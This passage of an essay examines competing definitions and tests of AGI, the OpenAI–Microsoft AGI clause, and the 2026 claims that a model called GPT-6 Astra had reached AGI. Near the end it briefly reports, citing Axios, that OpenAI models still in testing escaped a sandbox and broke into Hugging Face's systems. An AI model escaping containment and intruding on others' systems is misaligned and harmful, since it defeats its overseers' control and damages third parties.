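| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | At least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large set of exam questions |
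| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | 90% of interview-level programming problems solved on the first attempt |
| Other | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from instructions |

(A *Winograd schema* is a sentence whose pronoun requires common sense to interpret. If the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big, "it" must be the trophy.)

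Both questions were still open in July 2026, but that is weaker evidence about AI's abilities than it might seem. The limit on SAT exams was meant to stop a system from passing by practice alone, but modern language models have read so much of the internet that a developer would struggle to show that one had seen fewer than ten in training. The Loebner Prize stopped running after 2019. The weaker question might therefore stay open even if a model is capable enough, because nobody trains a suitable version and runs the tests. Marcus and Brundage avoided this problem by asking what was feasible, but that gave their judges more to argue about.

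The stronger question has a different weakness. Three of its conditions concern language and programming, and the fourth requires robotics. If the robotics condition is the last to be met, the resolution date will reflect when machines gained manual dexterity rather than general intelligence.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asks its panel of experts when most panelists will agree that AGI exists. The definition it gives them requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Because the criterion is a vote rather than a list of tests, developers can't train a model to meet it, and panelists can take account of any flaws they discover in existing tests.

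But panelists can raise their standards after each advance, and if they do, the question will stay open however good the systems get. The result also depends on who is on the panel. If 52 of 100 panelists think AGI exists, replacing three of those 52 with sceptics removes the majority, even though no system has changed. Publishing each panelist's reasons would help, because readers could then check whether someone who voted no named a missing ability or only expressed a new doubt.

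### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft and OpenAI have had a large financial stake in the definition of AGI. Microsoft started investing in OpenAI in 2019 and had put in more than $13 billion by October 2025. Under their agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, as *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* explains (Willison, 2026).

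| Date | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| 2023 (reported) | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI | Microsoft's exclusive rights |
| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | Exclusivity, revenue share and access to research |
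| April 2026 | No mention of AGI | Nobody | Nothing in the published terms |

The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 36-page contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. A court applying this definition would have needed to know which work counts, how to measure it, and how much supervision "highly autonomous" allows. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

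In 2023 the companies reportedly added a profit threshold. According to press reports recounted by Willison, documents that OpenAI gave investors said it would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. Futurism describes this as a further category called "sufficient AGI" and puts the figure at roughly $92 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft was aiming for the same return in early 2023.

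Verifying the profit threshold would still have required someone to judge a forecast, because the systems only had to be *capable* of making the money. As with the test of turning a modest sum into a million dollars, a narrow system could also meet the threshold while a general one missed it. The threshold makes more sense as protection for investors, since it kept OpenAI from declaring AGI to end the deal before the investors had earned their return.

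By 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were openly at odds. OpenAI executives had reportedly discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent that surpassed an advanced human programmer. This would have let OpenAI sell its products through Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed self-proclaimed AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", according to Slashdot's *What is AGI? Nobody Agrees, And It's Tearing Microsoft and OpenAI Apart*.

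In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI changed the procedure so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. It would keep access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel's verdict or through 2030, whichever came first. The changes also made the verdict less important, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last through 2032 even if OpenAI achieved AGI before then.

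An independent panel was an improvement, since OpenAI could no longer decide by itself whether it had achieved AGI. But the announcement didn't say who would sit on the panel, who would choose them or what test they would apply. If the parties haven't agreed on a test, the panel will have to decide what AGI means after seeing the system, which the parties needed to avoid.

In February 2026 the companies said the definition and the process remained unchanged. Two months later OpenAI (2026) announced new terms under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison inferred that the clause was no longer in effect. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed this in September, saying there was "no contractual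 AGI triggering anymore" (Axios, quoted in Tech Trenches).

The companies haven't said that they found the clause unworkable. OpenAI gave predictability as one aim of the new terms, and a date and a sum of money are more predictable than a judgement about whether AGI has been achieved. Still, the two companies had good lawyers, strong reasons to be precise and seven years to write a usable criterion for AGI, and they eventually did without one.

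Their difficulty was partly that OpenAI gained if the answer was yes and Microsoft gained if it was no, so each had a reason to dispute any ambiguous wording. Marcus and Brundage could leave much more to their judges because neither will lose much if the judges get it wrong.

### A framework for judging definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper by the management researcher J. E. Aguilera Briones, doesn't propose another definition of AGI. It provides a way to judge whether an existing one could settle a public dispute. He rates each definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

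- **Operationalizability:** whether competent people could carry out a test and agree on the result.
- **Generality:** whether the definition requires breadth across fields chosen beforehand, or success in conditions for which nobody prepared the system.
- **Autonomy:** whether it states clearly if the system must act on its own. A definition can say yes or no and get full marks, but silence gets a low rating.
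- **Comparison:** whether it specifies the people or the standard a system must match.
- **Stability:** whether the same rule gives comparable results over time. Any changes must leave a record and apply only to future results.

| Definition | Operationalizability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Better than people at most cognitive tasks" | partial | low | low | low | low |
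| OpenAI's charter | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Levels of AGI | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| *A Definition of AGI* | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| Chollet's learning efficiency, tested by ARC-AGI | high | high | partial | high | partial |

Aguilera Briones compiled the first row from common formulations rather than taking it from one researcher. He also considers the view that AGI has no shared definition. This view gets a low rating for operationalizability and no other ratings, because it offers nothing to test.

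He refuses to add up the ratings, since a total would hide the weaknesses that people need to discuss. He adds a separate audit of who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who may revise it. Readers should know about a company's financial interest, although that interest doesn't make its definition wrong. Under the 2019 contract, OpenAI filled several of these roles. In 2025, part of the certification moved from OpenAI to a panel.

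No definition gets a high rating for stability. Even ARC-AGI, whose designers announced and explained each new version, loses marks because scores on successive versions aren't comparable. The stability criterion helps guard against changing a test after seeing the results, but it doesn't show whether the change was justified. Someone could announce a harder test every year, document each change, and never admit that any system had passed. The criterion therefore needs the other half of the rule for telling evasion from learning, which requires evidence that the system lacks some ability.

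Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and assigned the ratings himself. He concedes that nobody has yet checked whether other raters would agree, and some of the ratings are open to dispute. For example, he rates *A Definition of AGI* high for operationalizability, although it leaves the choice of tests to the examiners. By his own rules, such a gap should reduce the rating to partial.

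### Rewriting one criterion

The last of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks shows how two opponents can repair a criterion before it matters. The task originally required AI to convert "arbitrary" proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check.

Someone in Brundage's position should refuse to sign this. A published proof may depend on hundreds of pages of earlier results that nobody has put into a formal library, so the system might have to formalise much of a field to convert one paper. And because the proofs are "arbitrary", the system would fail the task if a sceptic found a single proof it couldn't convert.

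The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task and discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had originally framed it. Marcus and Brundage then added a footnote limiting the test to proofs that quote theorems and definitions already in formal libraries, or that would need at most *N* pages of further reading. The system must convert 20 such papers from different areas, all correctly, and the judges have the final say.

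This is much better, because it has a fixed number of papers and a clear result, but each side could still object. Marcus and Brundage left *N* to be announced and didn't say who picks the papers, so an optimist could choose easy ones, or ones whose formal versions are already online, and a sceptic could choose the longest. A perfect score is also a harsh requirement, because a system that converts 95% of suitable papers correctly has only a 36% chance of getting 20 out of 20. If the pass mark were 18, that system would have a 92% chance of passing, and one that converts only 70% would have about a 4% chance.

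A sceptic would also want people to confirm that each formal theorem matches the one in the paper, as experts did for the Riemann hypothesis.

A version that both could sign might read as follows:

> A mathematician whom both sides accept draws 20 papers at random from ten areas of mathematics. All appeared after the system's training ended, and none needs more than 50 pages of results missing from existing formal libraries. The system has one week to convert each paper into Lean, with no human help. A conversion succeeds if Lean accepts the proof and two independent mathematicians agree that the formal theorem matches the published one. The system passes if at least 18 conversions succeed.

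The sceptic agrees not to demand perfection or search the literature for the hardest proof, and the optimist agrees to have no say in choosing the papers and no chance to prepare for them. Both can sign even if they disagree about how close AI is to AGI, because neither knows which papers the mathematician will draw.

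## Claims that AGI has already arrived, and how they were judged

Marcus and Brundage agreed on their terms before either could know the result. People who say AGI already exists have usually chosen a definition after seeing the system, or given none. Some have still argued the claim carefully, and their arguments are better than the announcements executives made in 2026.

### The argument from generality

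Agüera y Arcas set out his view in 2023 with Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford. As Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, the language models of that year already had the most important parts of AGI. Their argument has three premises:

1. A narrow system does only the tasks its engineers chose and trained it for. A general system can also do tasks they never thought of.
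2. Language models can do such tasks.
3. The mistakes they make show a low level of ability, not a lack of generality.

To support the second premise, they point out that the models could handle almost any topic, many kinds of task, dozens of languages, and images and sound as well as text. Most importantly, a user could describe a new task in the prompt, such as finding "equiantonyms", the two writers' word for opposites with the same number of letters.

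For the third premise, they compare the models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but we now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because people could program it for many kinds of calculations.

The comparison with early computers helps to explain their view, but nobody has shown that language models are general in a similar way. A general-purpose computer can in principle carry out any calculation if it has enough time and memory, so later computers improved mainly in speed, memory and reliability. A language model from 2023 could not have learned a bookkeeper's job by doing it for longer, because it retained nothing from one conversation to the next.

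Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also limit their claim to information tasks that people can describe in words and score with a number, which leaves out much of what people do at work. Marcus (2023) replied within a week or so in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. He recalled that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, apparently thought in the 1960s that computer vision would take a summer to solve. Minsky's error is a good reason to be careful about such claims, but it doesn't show which of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's premises is wrong.

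### The argument from fairness

In February 2026 four academics at the University of California San Diego made a stronger claim. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a comment in *Nature* that current language models have general intelligence comparable to a person's. (Leon Bergen isn't the Bergen who ran the Turing tests with Jones.) Their argument, as Johnson and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* report it, runs roughly as follows:

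1. Individual people have general intelligence, although nobody is perfect or masters every field.
2. We credit people with it because of how they behave, talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads.
3. We should judge machines by the same standard.
4. Current language models meet that standard.

Chen and his colleagues arrange the evidence for the fourth premise in three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, and the next is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. They say models have reached both. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because very few people manage it.

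They also argue that general intelligence doesn't require a body, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. They don't require autonomy either, and compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked.

The first premise is right, and it rules out many careless objections, such as that models sometimes make things up. The fourth is much weaker. The comment uses the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, but olympiads and conversations cover only a few of those tasks. Critics had complained that models need far more examples than a child does. Chen and his colleagues answered that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year. This is a fair answer about skill, but the comparison with a slow learner fails for a model that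 can't retain what it encounters after training, because ten more years of conversations wouldn't improve it.

The evidence also comes from several systems. GPT-4.5 passed Jones and Bergen's test, and other models won the olympiad medals. One commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) asked what the "it" is that people call intelligent, since people drew the lines between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and between two conversations with the same model. He concluded that the whole thesis fails. That goes too far, because an examiner can test one version of a model with one set of tools. But Chen and his colleagues would need a single system that does well on everything they cite as evidence.

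### Whether good behaviour is enough

Other critics attacked the second premise. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Feser (2026) says that the academics' case amounts to an appeal to the Turing test, which he argues can't distinguish intelligence from a clever imitation. He compares AI to stage magic, where we know that even a convincing trick isn't real magic because we know what kind of method the magician uses. He argues that computers similarly respond only to the physical properties of symbols, not their meaning, so a better program can only be a better imitation. He also calls the definition circular, because a "cognitive" task is one that requires intelligence.

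The circularity is easy to fix. Hendrycks and Burnell, with their colleagues, list the abilities they mean, so an examiner doesn't need a general definition of "cognitive".

A reader of Feser's blog answered his main argument with a reply written by Claude Opus 4.6. The reply was that neurons also respond only to electrical and chemical signals, and no single neuron understands the thought it contributes to, so if the argument works against computer chips, it should work against brains too. Another reader responded that philosophers in Feser's tradition accept this, which is why they hold that the intellect isn't material. This is consistent, but the argument can then persuade only people who already believe in an immaterial intellect.

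Other readers asked whether there was anything a machine would never be able to do because it lacked real intelligence. One of Feser's defenders replied that behaviour was irrelevant. If so, Feser could be right about minds without changing the result of any test of AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call objections like Feser's *prescriptive*, because they require a system to work in a particular way as well as pass the test. Gubrud said in 1997 that AGI needn't be conscious, and most definitions since then have concerned only what a system can do.

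The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who commented on Daily Nous and Leiter Reports, has a better objection. He imagines an enormous table that lists a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. A machine that looked up its answers in the table would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent, so intelligence can't consist of good behaviour.

Nobody could build this table, because an alphabet of 30 characters allows about 10¹⁴⁷ possible messages of 100 characters, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin is right that the table's size is irrelevant to his point about what intelligence is. But the size matters for testing, because a real machine that answers questions nobody has asked before must be doing something other than looking up stored answers.

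Maudlin also explains why the same behaviour can be better evidence in a person than in a machine. In a grocery shop we can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If we knew that people had spent years making objects that looked like apples, a glance would no longer be enough. For the same reason, we learn more from a human candidate's bar exam result than from a model's. This is a reason to test models more widely than people, which Chen and his colleagues consider unfair, but it isn't a reason to ignore the results.

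In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that we don't know how human minds work but do know how language models work. He argues that they predict the next piece of text, and that this explains their behaviour without reference to intelligence. He would accept a claim of AGI only if the machine's known mechanism couldn't fully explain what it did.

No machine could meet this condition, because a complete account of how any machine works would explain everything it does. Knowing that a model predicts text doesn't explain why it gets a particular proof right. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

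The most useful reply came from critics who named abilities that models lack. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, describes an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people but used different criteria, which the verdicts alone would not have shown. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, whereas the models tended to give confident answers.

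Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that models lack lasting goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and correct their work. Researchers can retest all of these claims on each new model, which is a great advantage over Feser's and Vannacci's objections, but it also means that the claims can go out of date. For example, the three critics dismissed the mathematical results of early 2026 as recombinations of known techniques, and would have to argue this again for later results.

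### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Company executives made similar claims with much less argument. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, suggested that some commercial models had already reached a kind of AGI, and said that Claude coded about as well as the company's best engineers. The coding comparison is impressive if true, but it covers only one occupation.

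In March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that AGI had been achieved. *Jensen Huang Says We've Achieved AGI* (2026) reports that he defined AGI narrowly, as an AI that could run a hypothetical billion-dollar company, and that he immediately hedged. TechSpot adds that he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. His definition has the same weakness as Suleyman's money-making test, since one lucky product could make a company worth a billion dollars. Agents can also be popular without being able to run a company.

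OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Axios covered it under the headline *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company's president, Greg Brockman, was more careful. Live Science quotes him as saying that people may look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". He also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to the AGI Society. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman left readers to decide for themselves and that OpenAI's official launch posts didn't use the term.

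Three days later Huang dropped his earlier qualification and wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra and added that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more to come. He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company, Crusoe, had built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. Lochmiller had called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI".

On the same day, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called for extreme caution and expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. His essay is compatible with Huang's post, since whether a system is dangerous is a separate question from whether it is AGI.

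The Next Web says Brockman was using OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems generally smarter than humans. It attributes this wording to the company's charter, but the charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. Someone could accept that Astra is generally smarter than most people and still deny that it can do most of their jobs without supervision. Information Age quotes Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, as saying that OpenAI's own definitions expose serious flaws in the claims about Astra.

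### What anyone had measured

On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared the evidence on Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. Because the executives had specified no test, the society used many of them, including Turing's game, the coffee, student and employment tests, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test, Google DeepMind's levels, and Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks.

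Some of the evidence came from Astra itself. ARC Prize had independently tested it on ARC-AGI-3, with the two scores that depend on the harness. The society also lists these results, most of which OpenAI reported itself:

| Benchmark | What the system does | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | solves very hard mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | operates a computer | 72.6% |
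| Agents' Last Exam | carries out tasks as an agent | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | works through typed commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | answers expert questions, with tools | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | follows office procedures | 41.4% |

These are strong results. When researchers released Humanity's Last Exam in 2025, with 2,500 questions from dozens of subjects, the models they tested scored between 2% and 14%, though Astra's use of tools makes its score hard to compare with theirs. But to decide whether Astra is minimal AGI, an examiner would also need to know how typical adults do on the same tasks. A score of 57% on expert questions from every field is probably far above any individual's, while 41% on office procedures might be well below an ordinary clerk's.

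For other tests the society had only results from earlier models. It marks both Turing's game and the Lovelace test as "Prior GPT evidence". It isn't safe to assume that a newer, more capable model would do at least as well. GPT-4.5's success in Jones and Bergen's test depended heavily on its persona, and GPT-5, a later model, won a smaller share of its games in the longer version. The conditions differed, but the result gives no reason to think that each new model seems more human than the last.

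The society says nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Two of the best-known proposals, the coffee test and the robot student test, require a body. The frameworks that assess abilities one by one don't, but neither Hendrycks's team nor Burnell's appears to have published a profile of Astra. Astra might do well on many of the untested abilities, but until somebody tests them, the claim that it has reached AGI rests partly on guesses.

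### Why another model's proof doesn't count

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result within days of the executives' statements. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then helped put it into a form that a computer can check. The AGI Society counts the result as evidence about what OpenAI is developing, but warns that Astra does not necessarily have all the abilities shown across several systems.

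AGI is a claim about one system. Suppose a company has one model that proves theorems, another that passes for human in conversation, and a third that learns new games quickly. The company could truthfully announce all three achievements, but each model would still have large gaps in its abilities. Together they would resemble MIRI's "Kludge AI", except that nobody has joined the parts into one system.

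The company could combine the models using a program that passes each request to the right one. The result would look like a single system, and Burnell and colleagues would test it as one. That is reasonable, but someone must build the combination and test it, because it could fail where the separate models succeeded. For example, the theorem prover might never receive something the customer had mentioned to the conversational model.

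The same rule applies to criticism of Astra, so a foolish mistake by an older or cheaper OpenAI model isn't evidence that Astra would make it.

### What the sceptics said

Hours after Huang's post, Marcus replied that it contained "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. He called it an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". His criticism is fair to Huang's post, but not to the arguments by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig or by Chen and his colleagues, who gave both evidence and definitions.

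Forrester, a research and advisory company, accuses critics of moving the goalposts. It points out that Marcus had helped to write *A Definition of AGI* but answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet, and that several of those tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. The bet is older than the paper, but a critic who has publicly supported two standards can always cite the harder one. Marcus would be more convincing if he said which one he would accept as decisive. Nobody had shown that Astra met either standard, so the choice between them made no difference to Huang's claim.

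Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra didn't fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. This was a prediction, not a report of a failure, and it is useful because people can test it. If a serious search found no such tasks, Walsh would have to admit he was wrong.

On 16 September Legg said it was premature to declare that AGI had been achieved. CNA, summarising a report in the *Financial Times*, says he was still comfortable with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. He had given the same figure before Astra existed, so its launch evidently didn't change his estimate.

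Hassabis also thinks AGI is still to come, but Tom's Guide reported in the autumn that he had shortened his forecast to two or three years, or 2028 to 2029. He and Legg are probably forecasting different things, though their dates are similar. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so if minimal AGI came in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034. Hassabis's definition requires everything the human brain can do, which is close to full AGI. Taken literally, his forecast has the harder standard being met at least two years earlier than Legg's schedule would. Either the two colleagues disagree about the pace of progress, or Hassabis has an easier standard in mind when he gives dates than when he defines AGI.

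### Who gains from each verdict

Most of the people who gave a verdict had something to gain from it.

| Who | Verdict on AGI in September 2026 | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | here | sales of chips, and the value of Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI |
| Lochmiller | here | a better story for Crusoe's lenders and investors |
| Brockman | probably here | customers and investors for OpenAI |
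| Legg and Hassabis | not yet here | Google DeepMind can still get there first |
| Marcus | not here | his reputation as a critic, and his bet with Brundage |

The Next Web reports that Crusoe had been raising about $3 billion. The AI Now Institute, which criticises the power of AI companies, says more generally that companies have made AGI's promised effects on society central to their pitch to investors. OpenAI no longer had a contractual reason to declare AGI, because its agreement with Microsoft no longer included the clause that had given it one.

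A person's motive matters most when they make a claim without evidence. Huang gave none, so readers had only his judgement to go on, and his interest in the answer is a good reason to discount it. ARC Prize's testers don't work for OpenAI and published both results, so readers can look at the scores and ignore what Huang wanted to be true. Likewise, the weaknesses Marcus and Legg name deserve more weight than their conclusions.

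### Whether there is a moment to recognise

Some people think the dispute is misguided because there is no moment at which AI becomes AGI. Chen and his colleagues themselves say that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to their comment, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so AI can have it in one sense and lack it in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that AI is moving along a single line towards the human level. They expect it to combine superhuman abilities with subhuman ones, in patterns unlike those found in people.

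An advance may look sudden because of how a test is scored. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig cite research by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo on tests that give no credit for partly correct answers. Suppose a model has to produce five digits and gets each one right independently with the same probability. If that probability rises steadily from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, the chance of getting all five right rises from 3% to 33% and then to 77%. The model seems to learn arithmetic abruptly, although its accuracy on single digits improved gradually.

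The term "AGI" can be vague without being meaningless. Nobody can say which lost hair makes a man bald, but some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't. Similarly, a pocket calculator clearly isn't AGI, and a system that could do every cognitive task as well as any person clearly would be. The vagueness affects the systems in between, including the ones people are arguing about. This is a good objection to Huang's flat statement, and equally to anyone who says flatly that Astra falls short without specifying a standard.

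The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI isn't a milestone, because AI's effects on the world depend on how people deploy it as well as on what it can do. If a model became able to do all of a bookkeeper's work, firms would still have to learn that it works, connect it to their accounts, decide who is liable for its errors and change how their staff check the books. That could take years, so little would change at first.

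This also weakens one argument against the claim that AGI has arrived. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate that AI will raise overall productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and evidence that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns. They find this hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But slow adoption could produce the same figures even if the systems were very capable, so the figures are better evidence about deployment than about whether AGI exists.

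Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing for most economic effects but less so for dangers, because a system can do harm before it goes on the market. According to Axios, OpenAI models still in testing escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The break-in depended on what the models could do and how well OpenAI had contained them.

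### Why people still need thresholds

People who write laws, contracts and safety plans have to specify when they apply, so they need a threshold even where no natural one exists. Drunkenness has no sharp boundary, but a legal limit on blood alcohol gives police and drivers a clear rule. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, and a driver just below it is hardly safer than one just above it, but it is much better than asking a court to decide in every case whether the driver was drunk.

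A threshold can be useful without mentioning AGI. The AI Act that the European Union adopted in 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. That number is a crude guide to what a model can do, but a regulator can check it. OpenAI and Microsoft replaced their AGI clause with dates and a limit on payments. A laboratory worried about cyberattacks can set a threshold for a model's ability to carry them out, and would need to act when a model reached it, even if the model did everything else badly.

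Some plans depend on how broad a system's abilities are. A test of hacking or mathematics wouldn't be enough for a government preparing for one system to replace workers in most office jobs. The government could list a range of occupations and act when the same system does the work in, for example, half of them to an agreed standard. This threshold would be close to a definition of AGI, but the government would only have to defend it as a sensible time to act, not as the true meaning of intelligence.

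People also need less evidence to take a precaution than to announce a discovery. Suppose extra security for a new model costs $10 million, and leaving it out would cause $1 billion of damage if the model had a dangerous ability. The security is worth buying if the chance of the model having that ability is above 1%. If the chance were only slightly above 1%, a scientist who announced that the model had the ability would almost certainly be wrong. A company can therefore act on a threshold long before researchers agree on how to classify its model. Legg's view that it was premature to declare AGI in September 2026 was no reason to delay precautions.
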